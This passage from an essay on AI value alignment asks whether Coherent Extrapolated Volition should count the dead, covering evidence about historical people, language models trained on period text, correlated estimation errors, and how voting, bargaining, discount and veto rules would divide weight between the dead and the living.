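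The Quakers of Pennsylvania come closer to a test, because some of them owned slaves and the pressure to stop came largely from other Quakers. Four settlers in Germantown wrote a protest against slavery in 1688, but the Philadelphia Yearly Meeting didn't bar slave owners from membership until 1776. The argument took 88 years, even though both sides shared a religion that taught that all people have an inner light. This is good evidence that argument can move people against their own interests. But it doesn't match the case Sobel asks for, because the two sides had nearly the same culture, and much of the argument relied on a belief in God that CEV might remove.

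### Growing up in mostly premodern company

Under "grown up farther together", the number of premodern people could affect the result even before the AI combines anyone's wishes. In a base of everyone who ever lived, 70% to 83% of people would be premodern. The living would therefore reflect mostly alongside premodern people, and might reach different values than they would among themselves.

A toy model shows how large the effect could be. Give everyone a number $x$ between 0 and 1 for how much they value honour above safety. Premodern people start at 0.8 and make up 80% of the base, while everyone else starts at 0.2. In each round, people move a tenth of the way towards the average of the whole group, $\bar{x}$:

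$$x_i^{\text{new}} = 0.9\,x_i + 0.1\,\bar{x}$$

The average is $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$, and it doesn't change from round to round, so everyone ends up close to 0.68. If the living reflected only among themselves, they would stay at 0.2. Giving the dead less weight when the AI combines the results wouldn't undo this shift, because even if only the living had a vote, they would now value honour at about 0.68.

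The effect disappears if people change their values only in response to good arguments. Suppose there is an argument against dying for glory that convinces everyone who understands it, and there is no equally good reply. One person who knew it could convert the rest, however many there were. With more premodern people, this would only take longer, and the AI can model as much time as needed. So the importance of numbers inside the extrapolation depends on how much of people's moral development comes from fitting in rather than from reasons.

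Yudkowsky wants the AI to include the social forces that make people nicer, and he thinks it might leave out others, such as the search for the most appealing trash-talk TV show, which nobody needs for moral growth. It might also leave out conformity. But the people being extrapolated have to judge which influences to leave out, and the people around them may already have shaped that judgement. For example, people in a society that values deference might not see it as a distortion.

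The AI could avoid some of this by teaching people the facts before they meet, so that the priests of Tlaloc, for example, would no longer believe in Tlaloc when they met the others. It could also extrapolate each era separately, so that the living reflected only among the living. But then the warrior would reflect only among people of his own time, which might preserve the values that worry people. There doesn't seem to be a neutral group to put him in, since a modern majority would probably make him more modern, and it would be hard to claim that the result was still his own view.

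The choice matters even more because so many people died as small children. Their extrapolated values would come almost entirely from human nature and from the upbringing the AI modelled for them. If the AI gave billions of these children medieval upbringings, it would itself create much of the premodern majority. If it gave them modern upbringings, far fewer of the dead would have premodern values.

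### When including the dead would matter

If extrapolation brought everyone to the same values, including the dead would neither help nor harm, because the AI would do the same thing with or without them. A premodern farmer would want what the living want about marriage, so it wouldn't matter that people like him outnumbered them. Including the dead could improve the outcome only if their values still differed from those of the living after extrapolation, and in that case their greater numbers could also make the outcome worse.

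But people who share the same values can still have different personal claims. Sobel points out that two people who each want the larger slice of cake have the same kind of desire but want different outcomes. A language activist who died in 1900 could come to agree with the living about every moral principle and still want *her* language to survive. Including her might change what the AI does for that language, although a standing rule could protect that interest without including her.

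A defender of the dead could also say that leaving people out is disrespectful even if it changes nothing. This is a coherent reason to include them, and under full convergence including them would require very little sacrifice from the living. But most defenders want to make the stronger claim that the dead should have some influence over what happens.

Premodern and modern values will probably converge only partly, if at all. Reflection should correct most factual mistakes, and people from every period may come to agree on a few basic goods. Disagreement seems most likely to last over ideals such as honour and obedience, which people want to keep even when they can predict losing them. How much of this disagreement the living could tolerate depends on the rule for combining volitions.

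Whoever chooses the base won't know in advance how far people will converge. If people converged completely, the choice would hardly affect the outcome, so the chooser should judge the proposal mainly by what would happen if convergence were incomplete.

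## Whether the wishes of the dead can be known

To work out what a farmer who died in 1300 would want if he knew more, an AI would have to know what he valued and why, because he might drop a belief that rested on a mistake but keep an ideal. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) requires a detailed model of each person's mind, and nearly everyone who has died has no brain left to examine.

### What the dead left behind

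Brains usually decay soon after death. In 2024, Alexandra Morton-Hayward and colleagues catalogued more than 4,400 human brains that had survived in archaeological remains, some of them about 12,000 years old. These brains are shrunken, and nobody has shown that the fine wiring that held their owners' beliefs is still there. Even if it were, these brains come from only about one in 25 million of the people who have died.

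The next best evidence is writing, which began in Mesopotamia around 3300 BCE. The Population Reference Bureau's figures imply that about 17 billion people had been born by then, assuming steady growth. Roughly five in six of the dead were therefore born after writing began, but very few of them learned to write. The historian William Harris argued in 1989 that more than nine in ten people in the Roman Empire were illiterate. David Cressy estimated that about 10% of men and 1% of women in England could sign their names around 1500. A common estimate is that about 12% of the world's adults could read in 1820.

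Most people who could write left nothing that survives, and those who couldn't appear mainly in records that someone else kept for other purposes. Domesday Book, the survey of England that William the Conqueror ordered in 1085, records about 270,000 people. It names the landholders but lists most peasants only as numbers, such as ten villagers and four smallholders on a manor.

Scribes mostly worked for temples, courts and rulers, so the written record favours literate men of rank. The collections researchers use today have the same bias. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) assembled 54 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English from 1700 to 1913. Nearly 98% came from books in Harvard's library, and 0.07% from trial records of the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, in which servants and thieves sometimes speak.

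The ancient record is far thinner. *Claudius Purus* is a language model trained only on text from before the Common Era. *Claudius Purus 110M* (2026) reports that its builders found 953 works they could confidently date and freely use, in six languages and from 21 centuries, totalling 25.85 million tokens. More ancient text survives, but this collection has only about one token for every 2,100 people born by 1 CE, on the Bureau's figures.

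Historical records occasionally preserve medieval peasants' own views. Between 1318 and 1325 Jacques Fournier, a bishop in the Pyrenees, questioned villagers about heresy while scribes took down their answers in Latin. One peasant from the area reportedly believed that the soul was only blood. An AI inferring his beliefs only from parish life and sermons would have concluded that he was an ordinary Catholic.

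### Values in wills and proverbs

Historical psychologists try to measure how people in the past thought, usually from what they wrote. *History LLMs*, by Göttlich, Loibner and Voth, describes two studies that use language models as research assistants. Ash and Xue classify proverbs to track values such as the work ethic during Britain's industrialisation. Cummins and Noble study religious language in wills from 1300 to 1850 and try to separate sincere faith from convention.

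A will may record what someone wanted but not why, and the reason matters when extrapolating what they would want if they knew more. Suppose two neighbours leave money for masses in identical wills, one because he fears purgatory and the other because respectable people do it. Learning that there is no purgatory would end the first man's wish, but the second might still want to look respectable. Wills also leave out most people, since the poor had little to bequeath and an English wife generally needed her husband's consent to make one.

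In 2024, the psychologist Michael Varnum and colleagues proposed training language models on historical text so that researchers could question the models in place of people who have died. ProgressGym, another project from that year, used text from the 13th to the 21st century to make 18 models, two for each century. It aimed to help AI systems keep up with moral change rather than to represent the dead. Its models were versions of Llama 3, a modern model from Meta, with extra training on old text, so even the 13th-century versions had already been trained on text from the internet.

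Language models have serious trouble writing as people did in the past. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) asked GPT-4o to continue passages from books published between 1905 and 1914. Even after it had seen 20 examples, its prose sounded like the twenty-first century. Further training on period text worked better. But experts shown one answer from a model trained this way, two from ordinary models and one genuine passage picked out the genuine one 56% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

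The experts also had trouble judging whether single answers were plausible for 1914. In an earlier test, three of them agreed only 79% of the time. They often had to look things up or decide how ethnocentric a writer of 1914 would have been. Judging a model of a peasant from 1300 would be much harder.

### Models that have read only old text

The obvious remedy is to train a model from scratch only on text written up to a cut-off date. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens also tested such a model, GPT-1914, trained only on books from 1880 to 1914. Its output matched the period's style but often made little sense. One answer included the advice that a photographic exposure "must not exceed one second at least".

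Luo and colleagues built a larger model, TypewriterLM, and compared it with four others. They asked each model about historical events and when they happened. An answer counted only if it gave the right year and some correct information that wasn't in the question. The table shows how the best version of each model did on events from before its cut-off.

| Model | English text it learned from | Size (billions of parameters) | Earlier events recalled |
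|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | London, 1800–1875 | 1.2 | 0% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | Victorian Britain, 1837–1899 | 0.34 | 0.2% |
| GPT-1900 | Before 1900 | 3.3 | 5.6% |
| TypewriterLM | 1700–1913 | 7.2 | 6.2% |
| Talkie | Before 1931 | 13 | 34.5% |

(Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model.) Ranke-4B, which wasn't in this comparison, is a family of models built by economic historians. The models were trained on 80 billion tokens, with cut-off dates between 1913 and 1946. Nearly all this work is in English. One exception is the Classical Chinese model in *Lüshi-1840* (2026), whose builders used a modern language model to sort the books by date.

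Models meant to be trained only on historical text still pick up later knowledge. TimeCapsuleLLM sometimes writes "Digitized by Google". TypewriterLM had information about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 because the library data dated some journals by the year they began. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) reports that talkie has information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Facts like these are easy to spot, but Luo and colleagues warn that later social *values* could also have leaked in, and that these are much harder to detect.

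Teaching a model to hold a conversation can modernise it too. Talkie's builders started with old etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and cookbooks, but then used Claude, a modern model, to score its answers and train it towards higher scores. After this training, an earlier version spoke in bullet-point lists. TypewriterLM's builders were stricter and allowed only answers that used the words of a pre-1913 source, apart from a few function words such as "the".

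Leaks matter for CEV even though extrapolation would add modern knowledge, because the AI has to start from what the person actually believed. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that Talkie calls a second world war unlikely and describes a 2026 of steamships and penny novels. An extrapolated person from 1930 would learn otherwise and might change their mind about much else. If modern opinions had already leaked into the model, the AI could wrongly treat them as the result of that reflection.

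### Sounding like someone from the past

Modern models are the best at imitating the past. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) contains 866 questions based on 187 texts published between 1831 and 1930. Some ask a model to write as a particular kind of person, such as a liberal British politician of the early 1840s. On writing tasks like this, GPT-5.6 scored 71.7, GPT-6 Astra 71.4 and Talkie 32.9, on a scale where genuine passages average 90.

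The modern models tend to exaggerate, putting "thee" and "thou" where nobody would have said them and making female characters too pious. This would be a bad fault in a value target, because an AI that exaggerated how much the dead differed from us would also exaggerate how much including them would change the target. The fault may not last, because scores have risen by 46 points since GPT-4o and strong models can usually tell their own poor answers from genuine ones.

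Even a perfect score would show only that a model can write what such a person might have published. Underwood and colleagues say that modelling texts may not be the same as modelling their writers' minds, and that published writing mostly reflects elite experience. A model of people picked at random from the streets of 1850 would need a different test, which the researchers think would be very hard to build.

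Researchers who use AI to simulate survey answers can correct its errors by comparing simulated answers with real ones. *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026) uses the gaps between the two in earlier American surveys to judge a new question. There are no surveys from 1300 with which to make this comparison for people who lived then. An AI could test its model of a woman who left letters by building it from half of them and predicting the rest. But success with letter writers would be little evidence of how accurate the AI is about people who couldn't write.

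### One estimate with a hundred billion votes

An AI might not need to predict each person's wishes correctly. Yudkowsky suggests that a population's wishes could be easier to predict than one person's, just as an election is easier to predict than your neighbour's vote. He imagines an AI that is 99% sure that between 78% and 82% of people would agree on something. This works if the AI's mistakes about individuals are independent, because mistakes in one direction then cancel mistakes in the other.

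An AI's errors about the values of most dead people wouldn't be independent. The AI would know nothing about a particular farmer except roughly when and where he lived, so it would give him and his neighbours the values it estimated for that time and place. If that estimate overstated how obedient people were to priests, it would overstate it for all of them.

Suppose the AI has estimates for $N$ people, each with variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two have correlation $r$. The variance of their average is

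$$\frac{\sigma^2}{N}\left[1+(N-1)r\right]$$

With $n$ independent estimates it would be $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent estimates that would be equally informative:

$$n = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)r}$$

As $N$ grows, $n$ approaches $1/r$. At $r = 0.3$, ten people give as much information as 2.7 independent estimates, a hundred give as much as 3.26, and a hundred billion give as much as 3.33. A headcount would still give that last group a hundred billion votes, even though their views would inform us only about as well as three independent estimates.

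The figure of 0.3 is only an illustration, and the dead lived in many different societies. If the AI made separate estimates for 1,000 societies, with unrelated errors, the total would rise to about 3,300. But the same AI would make all these estimates using the same ideas about human nature, so the errors could be related. If the errors for different societies had a correlation of even 0.01, the total would fall below 100.

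A count can also hide how little the AI knows. Suppose it thinks there is a 60% chance that nine in ten people from a medieval region would accept divorce after reflection, and a 40% chance that only one in ten would. Any one person then has a 58% chance of accepting it. If the AI gives each person their most likely answer, the count shows unanimous support. If it picks each person's answer at random using the 58% odds, the count shows 58%. Both results are wrong whichever possibility is true, and with millions of people in the count, the second would look extremely precise.

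A defender of the dead can fairly reply that people don't lose their claims because we know little about them. If all hundred billion of the dead wanted something, every one of them would count. We also estimate the views of eight billion living people by asking a few thousand. But pollsters can keep their errors mostly independent by choosing people at random and asking them. Nobody can do that with the dead, so adding more of them doesn't make the estimate more reliable.

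Yudkowsky's design partly allows for uncertainty about what the dead wanted. It gives less weight to wishes that are unpredictable or muddled, and he says the AI should never force a confident answer from a method that can't supply one. Under that rule, most premodern people would influence only matters where every reasonable estimate of their wishes agrees, such as wanting their children to live. The living already want that, so the wishes of the dead that carried the most weight would do little to change the result.

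### Whoever builds the model

People have forged statements by the dead before. In the eighth century, someone forged a decree in which the Roman emperor Constantine gave the pope authority over the western empire. Popes cited it for centuries, until Lorenzo Valla showed in 1440 that its Latin was wrong for Constantine's time. This kind of check is becoming less reliable because language models can imitate the prose of a period. When someone asks GPT-6 Astra for prose from 1884, a program that Underwood and colleagues trained to date texts usually dates the result to within four years of 1884.

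The builders of a value target that counts the dead would have to decide which texts to trust, how to estimate the wishes of people who left none, and what upbringing to imagine for those who died as children. Each decision could move billions of votes, and the dead couldn't object. Yudkowsky objects to programmers writing their own definition of wisdom into the AI's search for leaders, which he calls "taking over the world by proxy". Choosing the sources for the dead could have a similar effect, even if the programmers were honest and forged nothing.

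Talking to a model of the dead can also change what living people think of them. In *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026), 240 people talked to either Talkie or GPT-5.5 and tried to predict its moral judgements. Before and after, they rated how much people of a century ago valued being kind and honest, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average rating fell from 5.49 to 4.66 among those who talked to Talkie, and from 5.54 to 5.39 among those who talked to GPT-5.5.

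The researchers selected 12 questions from about 420 and chose which of Talkie's answers to use as the reference. They did this openly and for good reasons, and they warn that such choices can create the contrast a study reports. They also say that talking to such a model doesn't show what people of its period believed. If the living had to decide whether to add the dead to the base, whoever supplied the model might sway the decision by selecting questions and answers in a similar way.

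Separate teams could each reconstruct the same people from different sources. Comparing the results would expose errors that came from one team's choices, but not errors that all the teams took from the same surviving records.

### What a better AI could recover

A superintelligence would learn much more from the surviving evidence than historians can. By early 2024, three students had used machine learning to read more than 2,000 Greek characters inside a burnt scroll from Herculaneum that nobody could safely unroll. Museums hold many clay tablets that nobody has translated. Bones, DNA, field boundaries and folk tales may also hold more information about people's lives than anyone can yet work out.

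But an AI can't get more out of the evidence than is there. Let $X$ be the farmer's values, $Y$ everything that survives and bears on them, including what the AI knows about people in general, and $Z$ the AI's reconstruction. If it works out $Z$ from $Y$ alone, then

$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y)$$

where $I$ measures how much one thing tells you about another. This is the *data processing inequality*, and it holds however intelligent the AI is. If two brothers held different views but left exactly the same traces, the AI would have to give both the same estimate.

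On the standard view of physics, nothing completely erases information about the past, but an AI could not collect all the information it would need to work backwards to the farmer's thoughts. Some of the light that reflected off him escaped into space and is now more than 700 light years away, and nothing we send can catch up with it. The heat from his decaying brain spread through countless molecules in the soil and air. The AI would need extremely precise measurements of all of this.

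Many of the recently dead left letters, photographs, recordings and years of messages. An AI could probably model some of these people well enough to include them as individuals. But that would favour people who wrote a lot, and would add very few premodern people.

### Children who died before they had opinions

Infants are the hardest case because they never formed opinions that could be recovered. Even a perfect scan of a girl who died at three weeks wouldn't contain a view of marriage. Nor could anyone work out from it what view she would have formed, because that would have depended on her parents, her friends and chance events later in her life.

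Yudkowsky, discussing living infants, points out that a six-month-old doesn't want to become an adult. The plan for it to grow up comes from its genes and its parents. If an AI extrapolated only what was in the infant's mind, the result might be a very capable infant rather than a grown person. He sees this as another reason not to start by granting everyone a separate wish, since other people's hopes for the child would then have no influence.

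This suggests a reason to include living infants but not dead ones. A living infant will probably grow up, and the AI can leave questions open until she has views of her own. Including her in the base commits the AI to listening to her later. The girl who died will never form views, so somebody else would have to invent an upbringing for her before any could be attributed to her.

The correlation problem is also worst here. The AI would have almost nothing to distinguish one dead infant from another, so it would base its estimates for nearly all of them on a single guess about how human babies turn out. $r$ would then be close to 1, and billions of estimates would provide little more information than one. Older children had begun to form preferences, but almost none left any record of them. If everyone got an equal share, guesses about who more than 50 billion dead children might have become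 would get about six times as many votes as everyone now alive.

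## Whether the dead would outvote the living under different rules

How much those guessed votes matter depends on how the AI combines them. The possible rules can be compared on one dispute, whether people in 2300 may divorce. Suppose everyone now alive thinks they may, while some premodern people still believe, after extrapolation, that marriage should last until death. By the Population Reference Bureau's figures, the base would contain 97.56 billion people born before 1750, 11.49 billion born since then who have died, and 7.96 billion living people, for a total of 117.02 billion.

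### One equal vote each

A ban on divorce would need more than half the votes, or 58.51 billion. Assume that everyone born since 1750 sides with the living, and let $c$ be the share of the premodern dead who come to accept divorce. The ban then passes only if

$$97.56\,(1-c) > 58.51, \quad \text{that is, if } c < 0.40$$

So the premodern dead lose their majority once about 40% of them come to agree with the living. On the lower estimate from Random Lives, which starts the modern period at 1800 instead of 1750, 31% is enough. It is generous to assume that someone born in 1760 would side with the living, but dropping that assumption doesn't change the result much. Even if all the dead started out in favour of the ban, it would fail once 46% of them had changed their minds.

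The premodern dead wouldn't all have started with the same views, though. Roman law let either spouse end a marriage, which the medieval Church forbade. People who never wanted a ban count towards the 40% just as converts do, so a premodern position wins only if at least 60% of the premodern dead hold it. No single religion would come close to that share. Values that most farming societies shared, such as men's authority over women, have a better chance. But women were about half of the premodern dead, so if four in five of them rejected that authority on reflection, they alone would make up the 40%.

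People who died as children make up nearly half of the premodern dead, so the upbringing the AI imagined for them could also decide the result. If the AI gave them modern upbringings and they accepted divorce, the ban would fail even if every premodern adult supported it.

The dead would dominate even without a premodern bloc. If all living people voted together, they could change the result only when the dead were split more evenly than about 54 to 46. Otherwise, the AI would do what most of the dead wanted, which would often be what the living wanted too.

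### Rules that look for agreement

In Yudkowsky's 2004 essay, coherence depends on the strength of people's wishes as well as their number. He suggests that a strong, clear preference of 10% might balance "a minor, muddled preference of 60% of humanity", a ratio of six to one. The premodern dead outnumber everyone born since 1750 by five to one, so people born since then might block a half-hearted premodern wish to ban divorce. The living alone probably couldn't, because the premodern dead outnumber them by about twelve to one. Strength could also favor the dead, since a devout villager may have cared more about the sanctity of marriage than most people now care about the right to leave one.

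The rules also make it easier to block something than to bring it about. The agreement a wish needs depends on how much of the future it would rule out. Preventing one particular disaster rules out few possible futures, so it takes little agreement, while steering everyone into one way of life takes a great deal. A ban on divorce should also need a lot of agreement, even though it sounds like prevention, because it would rule out every future in which anyone can leave a marriage.

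Wishes far from people's present views also count for less, and their weight falls faster when they favor action by the AI than when they favor restraint. Yudkowsky imagines that people's distant future selves would probably place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody today could understand. The AI shouldn't fill people's lives with cheesecake on that basis, but it probably should stop them from destroying the cheesecakes they have. A villager from 1300 might have to change a great deal before he had any view about uploading minds to computers. By the same reasoning, his approval would give the AI less reason to upload people than his objection would give it to hold back.

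Under rules like these, adding people who disagree may lead to inaction rather than rule by premodern values. Suppose the AI acts only on wishes that 90% of the base share, and 95% of the living want it to develop a cure for ageing. If the base includes only the living, the AI goes ahead. If it also includes the dead and 60% of them agree, overall support falls to 62% and the AI does nothing.

Whether inaction hurts the living depends on what they can do for themselves. If the AI leaves marriage alone, people in 2300 can make their own divorce laws, so the living have in effect won that dispute. If it leaves ageing alone, people will go on dying until somebody finds a cure without its help.

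Deep enough disagreement could stop the project. If a young AI finds people's wishes too chaotic, Yudkowsky wants it to leave the question open, call a programmer or shut itself down rather than guess. The advice on Arbital is to ignore the areas where people disagree, and to rethink the method if they seem to agree on nothing. One of Yudkowsky's fallbacks is to extrapolate a single idealised "generic human". The number of dead people would then matter only if it changed the designers' idea of a typical human.

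Yudkowsky makes these protections optional in the same essay. He realised that a system requiring compromise on everything would also require compromise on whether to keep that requirement, which could leave humanity stuck with the programmers' first attempt. He therefore moved the rules about coherence and influence to a list of "auxiliary dynamics", optional rules for a society people might later choose. The first procedure could still include them, but only if they didn't make it too hard to change. He also thought that a sufficiently strong win might need the power to rewrite that procedure entirely. The premodern dead would hold 83% of an equal base, so if most of them agreed on something, they might have that kind of win.

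### A parliament of delegates

Arbital suggests handling disagreement with a *parliamentary model*. Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty*, proposed this model for a single person who doesn't know which moral theory is right. Each theory gets delegates in an imaginary parliament in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is to be right, and the delegates bargain and vote. Someone who gives utilitarianism a 10% chance and egoism 90% would live mostly for themselves but might donate to research on preventing human extinction, because the utilitarian delegates would give up almost everything else for that donation. In Arbital's version, the delegates represent people instead of theories.

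The delegates bargain as if an option with 7% of the votes had a 7% chance of winning, although the parliament actually chooses the option with the most votes. Otherwise, any group with more than half the votes could ignore everyone else. Newberry and Ord (2021) develop this idea in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* and point out that it gives even a large majority a reason to make concessions, since every vote for an option it dislikes seems to give that option some chance of winning.

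Vote trading is much better for the living than giving everyone one equal vote. Most dead farmers presumably cared less about strangers' divorces than about their own graves, families or faith. The living could promise to look after some of those things in return for votes against a ban on divorce. Arbital predicts that a small group strongly opposed to cruelty to animals would win this way, because few other people would care enough to resist.

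But the living would find it hard to concentrate their influence. Newberry and Ord point out that delegates can't gain more influence overall by treating every issue as vital. The living will have to eat, work and raise children in the world the AI helps to make, so they have a stake in nearly every decision and must spread their 7% across all those decisions. The dead could save their influence for a few matters.

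The trades also depend on considering many questions together. Newberry and Ord show that if the parliament voted on each question separately, it could prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Combining all the questions into one decision avoids this but would be far too complicated for a person, though a superintelligence might manage it.

### What happens if the delegates can't agree

How well each side does also depends on what happens without a deal. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, study this with the *Nash bargaining solution*, a standard formula for what two sides would agree on. It selects the deal that maximises

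$$(u_1-d_1)^{p_1} \times (u_2-d_2)^{p_2}$$

where $u$ is how good the deal is for each side, $d$ is how good the outcome without a deal is for them, and $p$ is each side's share of the weight.

Bargaining could start from a *random dictator* rule, under which, if talks fail, one person picked at random gets their way on everything. There is a 93% chance that this person would be dead. If all the premodern dead wanted to ban divorce, the chance of a ban would be 83%. Nobody would accept a deal worse for them than the random draw, so the living would bargain from a very weak position.

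Starting from the worst outcome for each side doesn't help much. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that with only two options, the formula then gives each side the same odds as the random draw. Like-minded people also count as a single party with their combined weight, so the premodern dead would keep the full weight of their numbers despite holding similar views.

A good compromise would help the living. In one of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's examples, each side values its own favourite at 1, the other side's favourite at 0 and a compromise at 0.7. For divorce, the compromise might be to let couples choose a marriage that neither spouse can end. With weights of 83 and 17, the formula recommends a 45% chance of a ban and a 55% chance of the compromise. The premodern side's expected value is 0.83, the same as without the compromise, but the other side's rises from 0.17 to 0.39. If neither side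 held more than 70% of the weight, the formula would recommend the compromise with certainty.

The position changes completely if the AI does nothing when no deal is reached. People can already divorce, so the living would start with what they want and could refuse any package that left them worse off overall, no matter how many dead people supported it. The dead might still have a strong bargaining position, because they don't need the AI's medicines, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note that whoever has little to gain from a deal is in a stronger position. Still, this starting point protects the living far better than the random draw does, and a builder could choose it simply because an AI that can't find agreement should leave things alone.

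The random dictator has another problem, which doesn't depend on the number of dead. Cederborg (2023), in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, imagines a tiny group of fanatics who sincerely want the AI to hurt all heretics as much as possible. Every delegate must treat the fanatics' few votes as a real risk of the worst punishment, so the heretics agree to a lesser one, which could still be horrific. Yudkowsky accepted the point in a 2023 note on Arbital. If 1% of people wanted to create a hell for everyone else, and hell were 100 times as bad as heaven is good, that 1% could take the whole future. Leaving out the dead wouldn't make this starting point safe, since 1% of the living is about 80 million people.

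Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively prefer a rule without bargaining, which adds up how strongly each theory favours an option, weighted by the theory's probability. Applied to people, the rule would multiply strength of feeling by headcount. To stop a ban that all the premodern dead wanted, everyone born since 1750 would have to oppose it at least five times as strongly as the dead favoured it.

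### How small a share would have to be

Supporters of a limited share would simply count each dead person for less. If each has a weight of $w$ and each living person has a weight of 1, the two groups are equal when

$$109.06\,w = 7.96, \quad \text{so } w \approx \tfrac{1}{14}$$

On the lower estimate in Random Lives, the break-even weight, at which the dead would equal the living, is about 1/7. If the dead born since 1750 side with the living, the premodern dead would need a weight of about 1/11 to equal everyone else.

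A weight of 1/14 is hard to defend as what a dead person is owed. If historians discovered that only half as many people had been born before 1750, the break-even weight would rise to about 1/8, although no dead person's claim would have become stronger. Anyone who picks the break-even weight is choosing it to produce a tie. A better rule could be justified without knowing how many people have died or what they wanted.

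Yudkowsky also warns programmers against flipping through acceptable solutions to find one that suits them especially well, which he calls gerrymandering. He would allow at least three tries, but he wants the programmers to rethink their whole strategy as soon as the first one fails, and he calls anyone who needs more than three incompetent. There are more than three ways to limit how much the dead count, and a builder who kept trying them until the living won would be gerrymandering in his sense.

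The best justification for a smaller share is that the dead have less at stake. Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that people should have power over a decision in proportion to their stakes in it. On this view, equal votes are appropriate when everyone has roughly the same stake, as citizens usually do in important elections. Feeling strongly about an issue isn't enough to justify extra power. The principle wasn't designed to exclude the dead, and Angell has applied similar reasoning to young and old voters.

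Under this principle, a dead person's weight would depend on the question. A farmer who died in 1300 has little or no stake in strangers' divorces in 2300, so he would have almost no say about them, but he might have a substantial say about his own grave. If a plan would destroy old burial grounds everywhere, and the average dead person had a tenth of the average living person's stake in it, the dead would still outweigh the living by 1.4 to 1. Someone who had chosen the principle only to protect the living would presumably want an exception for such cases.

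Stakes are difficult to measure. In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby object to Brighouse and Fleurbaey's way of weighting votes and defend another based on personal autonomy. That might give the dead even less weight, because they no longer have lives to run. Hedonists would give them none. The builders would therefore have to take a position on whether posthumous interests exist, which is one of the questions that already made the share of the dead controversial.

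### Discounts and time limits

Another way to limit the influence of the dead is to give them less weight the longer ago they died. Subtracting population growth from births in the Bureau's figures gives a rough estimate of deaths in each period. By this estimate, about as many people have died since 1865 as were alive in 2022.

If a dead person's weight halved every 50 years, the dead would hold 31% of the total weight and the premodern dead less than 1%. The farmer who died in 1300 would count for about 1/22,000 of a living person. The dead as a group would equal the living if each dead person's weight halved about every 130 years instead.

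A gradual discount is fair to people who died at nearly the same time, since twins who died a week apart would have almost the same weight. But it is hard to see why the passage of time should matter in itself. People's projects tend to fail and evidence of their wishes tends to disappear. These may be good reasons to give older generations less weight, but both happen at very different rates. An Egyptian official whose tomb records what he wanted may have a clearer surviving interest than someone who died in 1990 and left nothing. Assessing the projects and the evidence directly would be more accurate. A discount rate could also easily be chosen to produce a preferred result.

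A time limit would give the dead a full share for a while and then nothing. One model is the rule against perpetuities, which sets a limit of one lifetime plus 21 years. If anyone's lifetime could count, the rule would reach back to people who died in about 1883, because the oldest person alive at the end of 2022 was born in 1904. The roughly 7.1 billion people who have died since then would hold 47% of the base, and none of them would be premodern.

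Judges developed the law's limit to deal with family property, not to disadvantage premodern values. But someone still has to choose that limit over others, such as Jefferson's 19 years, which would leave the dead with only 12%. The best argument for having a limit is that it could apply to everyone, including people alive at the launch once they had died. A generation that accepted the same limit on its own influence would have a good answer to the charge of favouring itself.

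### A chamber for each era

The builders could also group people by era and give each era a chamber. If the premodern dead, the later dead and the living had one vote each, the later dead would hold the deciding vote on divorce. If the builders then split the premodern dead into an ancient and a medieval chamber, the premodern dead would have two of the four votes. The result would depend on where the builders drew the boundaries. They could require all the chambers to agree, but Guerrero points out in *Power Inversion Democracy* that a group that requires everyone to agree may be unable to do anything.

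Research on federations, where groups of different sizes send one delegate each, offers a less arbitrary way to weight the chambers. In *On the Democratic Weights of Nations*, Maaser and Napel (2015) ask which weights would give every individual equal influence before anyone's preferences are known. If people's preferences are independent and have the same distribution in every group, each delegate's weight should be proportional to the square root of the group's size. This would raise the living's share of the weight from 7% to 18%, but the premodern chamber would still have 61% and could pass the ban alone.

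The square-root rule provides even that modest protection only if the eras don't disagree as groups. Maaser and Napel find that once preferences divide along group lines, weights should quickly return to plain proportionality, which would give the premodern chamber 83% again. The rule therefore doesn't help in the situation that worries people most, where the premodern dead agree with one another and disagree with the living.

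The table shows how each rule would divide the total weight, using the Bureau's figures for 2022.

| Rule | Living | Dead born since 1750 | Dead born before 1750 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | 7% | 10% | 83% |
| Each dead person counts 1/14 | 50% | 5% | 45% |
| Three chambers, square-root weights | 18% | 21% | 61% |
| Weight halves every 130 years | 50% | 41% | 9% |
| Weight halves every 50 years | 69% | 30% | under 1% |
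| Limit modelled on perpetuities | 53% | 47% | 0% |
| Limit of 19 years | 88% | 12% | 0% |

### A veto without a vote

The dead could have a veto over certain AI actions instead of a share. This would suit Yudkowsky's view that the AI should be slow to act on a "yes" and listen carefully for a "no".

A veto protects whatever exists when the AI starts. It wouldn't affect the divorce dispute, because people can already divorce, but it would matter much more for new possibilities, such as the cure for ageing. If the dead could veto any change, they would have the most power over changes that living people badly wanted and couldn't make for themselves.

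A narrow veto is easier to defend. It might cover only permanent losses, such as the destruction of the last records of a language. Such a veto is justified because nobody can undo the loss, and this would hold whether seven or fourteen people had died for each living person. But a standing rule could prevent the same losses without including the dead in the base.

### A say only about oneself

Cederborg proposes changing the parliament so that the AI ignores any preference about a particular person unless the preference shows concern for that person's well-being or the person would approve of counting it. He designed this rule to protect people from fanatics, and it would restrict the living and the dead equally, so its justification doesn't depend on how many people have died. The farmer could have a say about his grave and reputation, but not about whether Anna and Tom may divorce in 2300.

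The number of dead people would matter much less under this rule, because a hundred billion people can each have a wish about their own grave without outvoting anybody. If these wishes conflicted with the needs of the living, for example over land, the AI could weigh the particular claims.

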